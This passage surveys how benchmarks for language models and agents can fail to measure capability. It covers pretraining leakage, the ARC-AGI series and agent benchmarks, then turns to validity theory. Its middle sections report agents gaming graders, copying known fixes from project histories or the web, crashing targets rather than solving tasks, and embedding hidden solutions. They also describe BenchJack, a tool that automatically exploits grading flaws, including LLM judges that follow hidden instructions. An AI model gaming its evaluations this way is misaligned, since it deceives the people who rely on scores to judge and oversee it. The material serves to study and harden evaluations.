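All of these splits depend on knowing what a system was trained on, which was easy when networks learned only from the benchmark's training set. A model pretrained on much of the web has been trained on many sentences with "hedgehog" as the object, so withholding that combination from COGS's training set no longer makes it new to the model. Najoung Kim, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky argued in 2022 that this uncontrolled lexical exposure leads researchers to overestimate how well pretrained models generalise.

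*The Validity of Evaluation Results* extended their experiment by replacing words in the benchmarks with items that do not occur in pretraining. The accuracy of pretrained models dropped sharply, while that of models without pretraining did not. The pretrained models had evidently relied on knowing the words. The drop may exaggerate the problem, however, because a pretrained model has learned a lot about how ordinary words behave but nothing about an invented string, and might handle the string badly for reasons other than a failure to combine words.

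Pretraining probably teaches models something general about structure, in addition to exposing them to the words. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, also did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch, although code contains some English in its names and comments. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made the results worse.

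A researcher who cannot inspect the pretraining data can test indirectly whether combinations are familiar to a model. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can easily ensure that a combination is new to a pretrained model, and compares scores on a random split with scores on supposedly new combinations. The models did much worse on the supposedly new combinations, which suggests that many of them were unfamiliar. Equal scores could have meant either that a model generalises or that it had already seen everything.

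Designers regain full control over what a model has seen when they train it from scratch. In 2025, Philipp Mondorf and colleagues published Compositional-ARC, which shows a system simple movements of shapes, such as shifting and rotating, and tests it on combinations of movements that it has not seen together. A network with 5.7 million parameters, trained by meta-learning, did better than much larger models such as o3-mini and GPT-4o. The comparison is uneven because the small network was trained on this type of puzzle and the large ones were not, but the small network cannot have learned the new combinations from the web. Most people want to evaluate pretrained systems, and this method does not help with those. For pretrained systems, a designer can keep the test secret and make each task new.

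### The ARC-AGI series

François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (2019), now called ARC-AGI-1, applies the idea of new combinations to whole tasks. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, the second transformed from the first by a rule. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The rules use a small set of concepts that people learn early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. The researcher Mithil Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, notes that every concept needed for the evaluation tasks also occurs in the training tasks. Each task's rule combines these concepts in a new way. Vakde's own system solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks. It is a small network trained from scratch on the puzzles alone, so pretraining cannot explain any of that result.

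Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 tasks unpublished. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the annual competition's technical report, describes two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. The "semi-private" set is used to test commercial models through their makers' online services, which carries some risk of leakage. The private set has never left the organisers' control, and entrants' programs run on it offline.

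The organisers have replaced the benchmark each time systems caught up with it. The winning entry of 2024 scored about 54% on ARC-AGI-1, and a preview of OpenAI's o3 then reached 88% on the semi-private tasks. With ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, ARC Prize kept the format but aimed to make the tasks "resistant to brute force", so that a program could not solve them by trying huge numbers of candidate rules. Models also seemed to have become familiar with the format. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the organisers' analysis, reports that models used the right colours for ARC's number codes without being told the code. Hiding the tasks does not prevent this familiarity, because developers can train on thousands of public or artificial puzzles of the same kind.

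ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, abandons static puzzles. It consists of small games without instructions, in which the system has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By November, leading models had almost solved all three versions. The table combines ARC Prize's official results with figures for the standard set-up reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*:

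| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, provider's set-up | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The last two columns differ in how much of a model's earlier work remains available to it. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it saves. The provider's set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The dispute began in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the score to the loss of the model's reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that it uses one set-up for all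 providers to keep the comparison fair. The standard set-up is better for comparing models, but a low score in it does not show that a model cannot work out the games.

Leakage may explain part of the commercial models' scores, but it cannot explain the competition results. On the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, Yi-Chia Chen's offline system scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry. Several copies of an openly available language model each write and test programs that might perform the transformation, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. In the games, the system records confirmed and rejected rules in files. It scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards.

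How a model plays can also be evidence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier version of Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels and wrote out the games' mechanics as logical rules. A system that relied on trial and error would need more actions. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

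### Checking the rule as well as the answer

A hidden task prevents a system from memorising the answer, but it may still allow a shortcut within the task. A few example grids, like any finite set of items, fit many rules, and some unintended rules also give the right answer for the test grid. Beger, Yi and colleagues therefore asked models to state their rule along with their answer in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC-AGI-1 with 480 tasks, each built around one concept such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

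In one task, each example is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the colours that occur least often, sorted them by their code numbers and chose the second one. This rule fits the examples and gave the right answer, but it would fail on a row where the middle colour was the most common. Gemini 2.5 Pro also used the code numbers in a task about removing the top and bottom objects. The numbers exist only because testers convert the coloured grids to text, and have nothing to do with the concept.

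OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid for 75.6% of the tasks when it was given them as text and had programming tools. People, who saw the tasks as pictures, got 73% right. But about 27% of o3's right answers came with a rule that was wrong or did not use the intended concept. The figure was similar for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. So o3 used the intended concepts less often than people did, despite its similar accuracy.

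The human figure is uncertain because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for right answers. If all of those rules had been unintended, the human total for unintended rules would have been 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than 20 points. People also saw pictures, so they had no code numbers to exploit.

A model might not have followed the rule it stated. In over 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues examined, including wrong answers, the stated rule would produce the answer the model gave. This makes the rules reasonable evidence of how a model reached its answer, though it could have found the answer another way and then written a rule to match. The researchers also ran 48 tasks three times each, and a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of them, so the percentages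 describe general tendencies rather than fixed strategies.

Scoring only the answers overestimated o3's grasp of the concepts when the tasks were given as text, but underestimated it when they were given as images. With images, o3 produced the right grid for 29.2% of the tasks but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often identified the transformation but failed to produce the correct grid, partly because the models had trouble determining a grid's size from an image.

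Beger and colleagues did not test the models that have since nearly solved ARC-AGI. Their preliminary experiments on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 suggest that models overfit to the standard number codes there as well. A designer could check for this with little effort by giving each task several times with the codes shuffled and counting it as solved only if every answer is right. Judging the stated rules takes more work because it requires people who know the intended concept. When four such people independently classified the same 192 rules, any two agreed on about 85% of them.

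## Shortcuts in the scoring of agent benchmarks

An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that works in software over many steps, such as running commands, editing files or clicking through a website. It sees the result of each step before choosing the next. Benchmarks for agents usually provide an environment and a goal, and a grader then inspects what the agent has changed, rather than comparing a single answer with a gold answer. The agent changes a program in SWE-bench Verified, and a database of orders and bookings in τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

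An agent can succeed in ways that a system answering questions cannot. It may find the solution on the disk or the web, interfere with the program that grades it, or hand in bad work that the grader accepts. Even if the tasks are flawless, these shortcuts can make the scores useless as a measure of the capability.

The environment can also distort scores even when agents take no shortcuts. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

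### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, divide the inference from a score to a capability into two steps. Each step has its own condition:

- **Task validity:** a system can complete the task if and only if it has the capability.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader reports a pass if and only if the system completed the task.

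Some airline tasks in τ-bench violate task validity. In these tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. An agent that does nothing therefore passes. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The grader correctly records that nothing changed, but the agent can pass without reading the rules.

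KernelBench violates outcome validity. It tests whether agents can write fast programs for graphics processors, and its grader compares each program's output with that of a correct program on random inputs. ReLU, a common function, returns 0 for every negative number, so a program that always returns 0 will pass as ReLU if all the test inputs are negative. Zhu and colleagues estimate that weak test inputs inflated KernelBench scores by 31 percentage points. They also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them.

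Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and flaws in outcome validity in seven. Both conditions are "if and only if" because a benchmark can also give capable systems failing scores. For example, the websites in WebArena, a test of web browsing, limited how often agents could send requests, which stopped some agents from finishing their tasks.

A simple formula shows when each kind of grading error matters most. Let a be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, r the chance that the grader rejects good work, and f the chance that it accepts bad work. Then

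expected score = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f.

Suppose a grader fails 10% of the tasks an agent completes (r) and passes 10% of those it doesn't (f). An agent that completes 20% of the tasks scores 26%, because most of the errors are undeserved passes. An agent that completes 95% scores only 86%, because most of the errors are undeserved failures. In practice, f depends on the agent as well as the grader, since some agents look for weaknesses in the grader that others never notice.

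### An automated attack on ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned their conditions into a checklist that people have to apply by hand. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent first works out how the benchmark produces its scores and where the grader handles material that a tested agent could have altered. It then searches for eight kinds of flaw, which Wang and colleagues compiled from past incidents. Finally, it writes a program that aims for the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions that a model would have during a real test.

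The table describes the eight kinds of flaw and counts the benchmarks in which each was a main reason the attack worked. Some benchmarks had two such flaws.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can alter the grading | 4 |
| Trust in unreliable reports | The grader believes results that the agent could have influenced | 4 |
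| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solution | 2 |
| Unsafe execution | The grader runs the agent's material as part of its own program | 2 |
| Weak text matching | An answer passes because it contains the right words | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring rules | The rules reward something easier than the task | 1 |
| Persuadable judge | A language model that grades the work follows instructions hidden in it | 0 |
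| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require | 0 |

BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a task. The exception was AgentBench, a varied collection in which the attack worked on only some kinds of task. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in total. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to its vulnerability. Dozens of flaws in individual tasks may barely change the score, but one flaw in the shared grading program can make it meaningless.

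Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. The original attacks almost entirely stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones when it attacked the repaired versions. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Two further rounds brought the share below 10% on all four and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, remained highly exploitable after the first repair. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to basic design choices that a small repair cannot undo, like running the agent and the grader together.

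As with a low score on a partial-input test, a result of zero means that BenchJack found no attack, not that none exists.

### Shortcuts that agents have actually used

BenchJack shows what a determined attacker could do to a benchmark, but finding out whether published scores came from shortcuts requires records of what the agents did.

Some published agent scores relied on shortcuts. The Terminal-Bench team removed one company's agent from its public rankings because the agent contained encrypted solutions. It removed another because the developers had given the agent the test files, by accident according to the company. A third agent had downloaded solutions from the internet in several tasks, and the team changed those results to zero. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, although roughly a quarter of its correct answers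 were fixes copied from the projects' version history.

Estimates of how often agents succeed by cheating vary widely. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported on a search of the center's own test records. Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where some agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% of runs succeeded by finding later versions of the code and 0.2% by gaming the grader.

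Jain reports a far higher figure in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, for a newer model on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Cursor, the coding-tools company where Jain works, had a language model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web, instead of working it out.

When Cursor removed the projects' history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model could evidently solve most of the tasks for which it had looked up the answer, so less than 63% of its score was undeserved. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which describes a revision of SWE-bench Pro by researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI, reports a similar result. One leading model had copied solutions from the website GitHub on 351 tasks that it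 passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them. Copying therefore makes a pass poor evidence of the capability, but it doesn't show that the model lacks it.

More capable models do not always take more shortcuts. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models to judge 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They counted a run as a violation only if the record showed a specific way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and an effect, or intended effect, on the grade. For each developer, they compared models on SWE-bench Pro tasks that all of those models had passed, and counted the tasks with at least one violation:

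| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The models did not all run under the same conditions, and the newest ones were compared on somewhat different sets of tasks. The difference in tasks explains little of the drop in the shortcut rate from Anthropic's Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, since Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that both models passed. Rates were much lower on Terminal-Bench, where GPT-5.6 Sol's was 13%, so the frequency of shortcuts depends on the benchmark as well as the model.

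These rates also depend on how accurately the automated judges classify runs. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on the exact category of 31, and the judges had put all 31 in the same categories. That is encouraging, but the sample is small and excludes the eight harder runs, on which the researchers disagreed.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants shortcuts, such as a hidden solution, and records whether the agent opens them, so it needs no judge. Every recorded case is genuine, but the method cannot detect any other shortcut, so its rates are minimums.

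### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the new benchmark as a more reliable measure of the ability to solve real software problems. The original SWE-bench had underestimated that ability because many of its tasks were unclear or had tests that rejected good solutions. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review the tasks and assigned three to each task, who rated its faults from 0 to 3. It discarded every task in which at least one reviewer reported a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one.

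The reviewers rated whether each description was clear and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They could mention tests that were too easy to fool only in a space for other comments, so the review was much better suited to finding tests that failed valid solutions than tests that passed invalid ones. OpenAI also warned at the time that models had probably trained on the public code the tasks came from.

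The benchmark still seemed sound when Brand and Denain (2025), writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that 5–10% of its tasks were faulty. They were more concerned about what it covered. Reviewers had judged that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour, and nearly half the tasks came from one project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain concluded that a high score would show that a system can make small, well-described repairs to familiar Python programs. The benchmark therefore under-represented software engineering as a whole.

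In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. It audited 138 hard tasks, with at least six engineers examining each one. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the repair. In another 18.8%, they checked for things the description did not mention. One task came from a change that had corrected three faults in a mathematics program, and the tests covered all three even though the description mentioned only one.

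If a system without inside knowledge failed all of the roughly 82 tasks the audit found flawed, it could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score was already within three points of that. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including the one that required `edit_only`. Further gains were therefore likely to come largely from models having seen the tasks in training. For this reason, OpenAI stopped reporting scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

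Epoch AI's page on *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI's version of the benchmark blocks internet access and deletes any project history later than the bug report, which prevents agents from looking up the fix. These measures do not remove fixes that a model has memorized or correct tests that are too strict.

SWE-bench Pro soon had the same problems. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. Some faults could cause correct work to fail. Others let incomplete work pass, and for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the main fault human reviewers chose most often. According to The Decoder, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings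 because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, which took 23 engineers 404 hours. Whenever an engineer rewrote a faulty task description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the task from the new description alone. The researchers rejected the revision if that solution failed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the remaining 642 tasks without web access. Since it could not look up solutions, the score is strong evidence that it can do work of this kind, although the projects are public and it may remember some of them.

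### What engineering can close

An agent can exploit anything it can read or change, so an agent benchmark offers many more shortcuts than a list of questions does. A designer can still remove some classes of shortcuts without knowing what a particular agent will try. Dan and colleagues allow the agent to contact only the model that runs it. They copy its changes to the program into a fresh environment and run the tests there, so nothing else the agent changed can affect the grade. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark that also runs the agent's program under an account that cannot read the expected results or write the score. The benchmark changes some of the public tests so that a program that only stores the published answers will fail.

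These measures block a whole class of shortcuts at once, as does the inference benchmark that pairs each hypothesis with three premises. Designers of ordinary question benchmarks can seldom do this for patterns in language, because the words that reveal an answer may also be needed to ask the question.

Blocking one route to an answer may leave others open. Luo and colleagues describe a repair that stopped a recorded shortcut, but the agent could still reach the same protected information another way. After each repair, they therefore replay the old shortcut, run new attempts, and check that honest solutions still pass. They need the last check because a grader that rejected everything would also be impossible to exploit. In their three case studies, no attempt against the final repairs reached the protected information, and every new pass was legitimate. Poolside, which develops coding models,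 is less optimistic in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. It investigated a suspicious jump in its own model's score on SWE-bench Pro. It easily closed the first leak, in the projects' histories, but found further shortcuts that it could not prevent by repairing the benchmark alone.

Isolation also doesn't fix weak tests. The tests for a programming task, like any finite benchmark, will accept some wrong programs, and some sets of tests accept very poor ones. One SWE-bench Pro task asked for a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but its tests covered only what should happen when something went wrong, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks whose tests were inadequate in ways like this.

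Designers should perhaps leave some shortcuts open. Programmers routinely search the web and read a project's history, and Jain notes that some benchmarks are meant to test how well agents use such material. Finding an existing fix is part of the skill if the benchmark is meant to measure whether an agent can get software fixed by any legitimate means. A designer who wants to measure whether the agent can work out a fix itself has to keep existing fixes out of reach.

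## What it means for a benchmark to measure a capability

A designer who has blocked every known shortcut still has to explain what would make the score a measure of a capability such as reasoning. Psychologists have argued about the same question since the 1950s, because their tests are also meant to measure things nobody can observe directly. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, notes that no definition of validity has everyone's support. The three accounts that matter most for benchmarks base validity on how scores on different tests relate to each other, on the argument for a particular interpretation of the scores, or on what causes the scores.

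### Validity as a place in a network

An employer can check an aptitude test against later performance at work, but nobody has a perfect measure of anxiety to check an anxiety test against. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed a way to validate such tests. It starts from the view that saying what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. These laws, which may be statistical, link constructs to one another and to things people can observe, and together they form a "nomological network". A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and a test gains support when the network correctly predicts its scores.

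In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, the scores should also correlate with other people's ratings of how tense the students are and with scores on an existing anxiety scale, and they do, at 0.45 and 0.68. If it measures ambition, the scores should be related to the students' career aims, but they hardly are.

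A failed prediction is harder to interpret because the test may not measure the construct, the network may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. A researcher who responds by changing the network has in effect redefined the construct, and Cronbach and Meehl require fresh data to test the new version.

Borsboom (2003), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, objects that psychologists' networks are too sparse to identify anything. If a theory states only that intelligence rises with general knowledge and falls with criminal behaviour, many other traits fit the description. Even a perfect correlation does not show that a test measures the right thing. For example, the loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning vary together because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge. An instrument that measures the thunder still does not measure the lightning.

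### Validity as an argument for an interpretation

Cronbach and Meehl had also written that researchers validate a principle for making inferences, not a test. Samuel Messick made this idea central in 1989, when he defined validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on test scores. Michael Kane later developed a procedure for making such judgements. The person making a claim sets out each step from the score to the conclusion and supports it with evidence. For a benchmark, the steps might lead from the recorded answers to a score, from that score to the expected score on similar items, and from there to a capability.

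The same scores can support one claim and not another. Messick (1990) writes in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* that validity is a matter of degree and changes with new findings. On this view, the case for reading SWE-bench Verified scores as a measure of programming skill weakened when OpenAI published an audit in 2026 that found overly strict tests, even though those tests had been in the benchmark since 2024.

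Borsboom tries to refute this account with a test whose only instruction is to write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets the scores as measuring no psychological attribute. The evidence strongly supports that interpretation, so it is valid under this account, even though the test measures nothing. A defender could reply that the account covers only interpretations of the form "this test measures that attribute". Borsboom answers that such an interpretation is acceptable only if it is true, so the word "valid" adds nothing to "true".

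*The End of Construct Validity* (2009) gives the example of phlogiston, a substance that scientists once believed burning things released. If validity is the strength of the evidence, their interpretations of phlogiston measurements were valid in the 17th century and became invalid when the theory collapsed. That result is less absurd than it sounds, because people can have good evidence for something false. Part of the dispute is about whether "validity" should mean that a claim is true or that the evidence supports it. Borsboom uses "validity" for the property of the test and "validation" for finding out whether the test has it.

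He also complains that Messick's concept of validity is too broad. It includes the social consequences of using a test, which can conflict with accurate measurement. Suppose a medical school selects students from several ethnic groups by their IQ scores. If the groups differ in how widely their intelligence varies, a test that measures all of them without bias will generally predict performance differently in each. The school would then need a different pass mark for each group to choose the best doctors, which many people would consider unfair. Combining accuracy, usefulness and fairness into one degree of validity would hide the choice between them.

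### Validity as a cause of the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Bathroom scales do not measure height, even though height and weight correlate at about 0.80, because the scales respond to weight. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how an attribute affects people's answers instead of how it relates to other attributes. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues also defend a causal concept of validity in *Rethinking psychological measurement*.

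Borsboom claims only that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their test scores, possibly together with other causes. He does not make the stronger claim that a person's intelligence causes that person's score. Differences in intelligence either help cause differences in a test's scores or do not, so validity has no degrees, although a valid test can still be imprecise.

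The main difficulty is showing that the attribute a benchmark is meant to measure exists. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that this is especially hard for language models. Nobody has made clear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave in ways that resemble human reasoning.

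### One benchmark and two systems

Suppose a language model and a lookup table containing only the published answers both score 100% on a benchmark of 10,000 reasoning problems.

On the network account, the table's score is misleading because a good reasoner should also do well on other logic puzzles and number sequences, and the table fails them all. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with coaching. If coaching raises pupils' test scores but doesn't improve their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. But a programmer could extend the table with the answers to every other test in the network. Its scores would then fit all the predictions, and only a new test would show that they are misleading.

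On the interpretation account, the verdict depends on the claim. Both systems answered these 10,000 problems correctly. The claim that a system can solve new problems of the same kind is false for the table and needs evidence for the language model, such as results on problems written after its training. Knowing how the table works also counts as evidence, so adding more answers to it would not support the claim. An evaluator who did not know how the table works might have good evidence for the false conclusion that it can solve new problems.

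On the causal account, stored answers produced the table's score, even if no one knows it. Whether the benchmark measures reasoning in the language model remains undecided until someone shows that reasoning is a real attribute of such models and that it affects their scores.

| System | Network account | Interpretation account | Causal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with this benchmark's answers | Fails, because it does badly on related tests | Supports only a claim about these items | Fails, because reasoning did not cause the score |
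| Table with the answers to all related tests | Passes until someone adds a new test | Supports only a claim about the stored items, if evaluators know how it works | Fails for the same reason |
| Language model that does well on related tests | Passes | Depends on the claim and the evidence | Undecided |

On the causal account, the benchmark could be valid even though the table passes it, because Borsboom's conditions allow scores to have several causes. If differences in reasoning among language models cause differences in their scores, the benchmark measures reasoning in those models. An evaluator would still have to find out whether any particular score came from reasoning or from stored answers.

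### The case for networks

Freiesleben prefers the network account for language models. It does not require proof that reasoning exists inside a model, and it gives designers more help than the interpretation account, which explains how to defend a claim about reasoning but not what reasoning is. Defenders of the interpretation account can accept this without giving up their view, since Kane himself thought that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network. The network can define the construct, and the argument can connect that definition to a particular use.

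Freiesleben responds to the objection that networks are too sparse by arguing that researchers can easily run one model on many benchmarks, whereas psychologists have trouble testing the same people on many constructs. He suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels: narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory, and a general factor that explains why the capabilities tend to be correlated. In his example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence.

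More data would make the network denser but would not fully answer the objection. If larger and better-trained models improve at most tasks, many of the predicted correlations will appear whether a benchmark measures reasoning or familiarity with common question types. Predictions that two abilities will be unrelated are therefore especially informative.

Defenders of the causal account can appeal to interpretability research, which studies how neural networks work internally. If researchers found the components responsible for reasoning and showed that changing them changed the scores, they would have evidence for both of Borsboom's conditions. Freiesleben replies that existing results mostly concern narrow topics, such as a model's information about Paris, its representation of the Golden Gate Bridge or its method of addition. A set of such findings does not identify a mechanism for reasoning.

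The causal account may not require such a mechanism, since it concerns differences between systems. A researcher could change something that should affect reasoning and little else, then check whether the scores change as expected. Pfungst ran this kind of experiment when he kept his head down and Hans kept tapping. But the researcher would still need a reason to call the altered property reasoning rather than, say, memory, and that requires a theory of how the two differ. The causal account therefore needs something like a network to identify the capability.

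Freiesleben considers two other replies. One is to stop attributing capabilities to models, which he rejects because talking about capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. The other is to treat a capability as just the behaviour. Since success on one test does not cause success on another, this reply leaves only correlations between behaviours, which is close to the network account.

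The network account also depends on the causal one, because it needs a requirement about where a score came from. Freiesleben requires test items to be independent of the systems being tested, because otherwise a score may reflect memorised answers. Without this requirement, a model trained on every test in the network would be in the same position as the larger look-up table.

### What it is to have a capability

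None of the three accounts specifies what a model must be able to do, and under what conditions, to count as having a capability. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone applied the distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a person or system knows, and performance, which is what it does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. For example, a tired speaker can make grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar.

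Firestone argued that people and machines can perform differently for reasons unrelated to competence. For example, changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice can make an image classifier give a wrong answer. This difference may arise partly because human eyes cannot detect such fine detail, and we can learn little from that about how either people or machines recognise objects. He recommended giving people and machines similar limitations and equivalent tasks before comparing them.

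Performance can also underestimate competence. For example, OpenAI's o3 sometimes stated the intended rule of a ConceptARC puzzle shown as an image but failed to produce the right grid. However, anyone can attribute a failure to a performance limit rather than a lack of competence. That explanation is convincing only if someone identifies the limit, removes it and finds that the system then succeeds.

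Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) that, roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. A model that has learned to refuse requests for computer viruses may therefore still be capable of writing them. The look-up table lacks the capability to solve reasoning problems, because no way of asking would get it to solve new ones.

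The definition depends on what counts as trying when a system may have no intentions. On the SCAN navigation commands, one language model mostly failed when its prompt contained ordinary step-by-step examples, but almost always succeeded when the examples divided long commands into shorter ones. The second prompt may have got the model to use an ability it already had, or it may have supplied part of the solution. Training a model further on the task makes this problem worse, because the training can create the capability the tester wanted to detect.

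A conditional definition also depends only on a system's results. A complete lookup table would always classify 20-bit inputs correctly, so under this definition it would have that capability. Kalaitzidis argues instead that a benchmark should detect the mechanism behind the capability. He applies this view to a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux and colleagues for machines that learn autonomously. On one theory, learning means correcting errors through continuous feedback from the environment. Counting the attempts a system needs to reach a set standard cannot show whether it learns this way, because a system whose internal settings never change might also reach the standard.

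The right view depends on the claim. A buyer who wants a robot that adapts to new kitchens may need only evidence that it does so reliably, but a scientist who claims that the robot learns as animals do needs evidence about the mechanism.

### Why a test for people may not work for models

The validity of a test depends partly on who takes it. Von Osten asked his horse Hans ordinary school questions. A child who can give the factors of 28 has usually learned some arithmetic, so an examiner can safely infer that from a correct answer. Hans found his answers by watching the examiner's head, so the same question measured something other than arithmetic in him.

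Tests for people are designed to prevent the shortcuts that people take, but language models can take different ones. A model may have trained on the questions, and Freiesleben points out that this would make even an established intelligence test partly a test of memory. A model may also receive the test in a different form. For example, o3 used colour codes in puzzles that people saw as pictures.

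An examiner can learn a lot about a person from a short test because many human abilities are correlated. Someone who reasons well usually has a good working memory, so the examiner can use a reasoning score to predict performance on other tasks. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some language models reason very well but have poor working memory. If so, the same score supports fewer predictions about a model than about a person.

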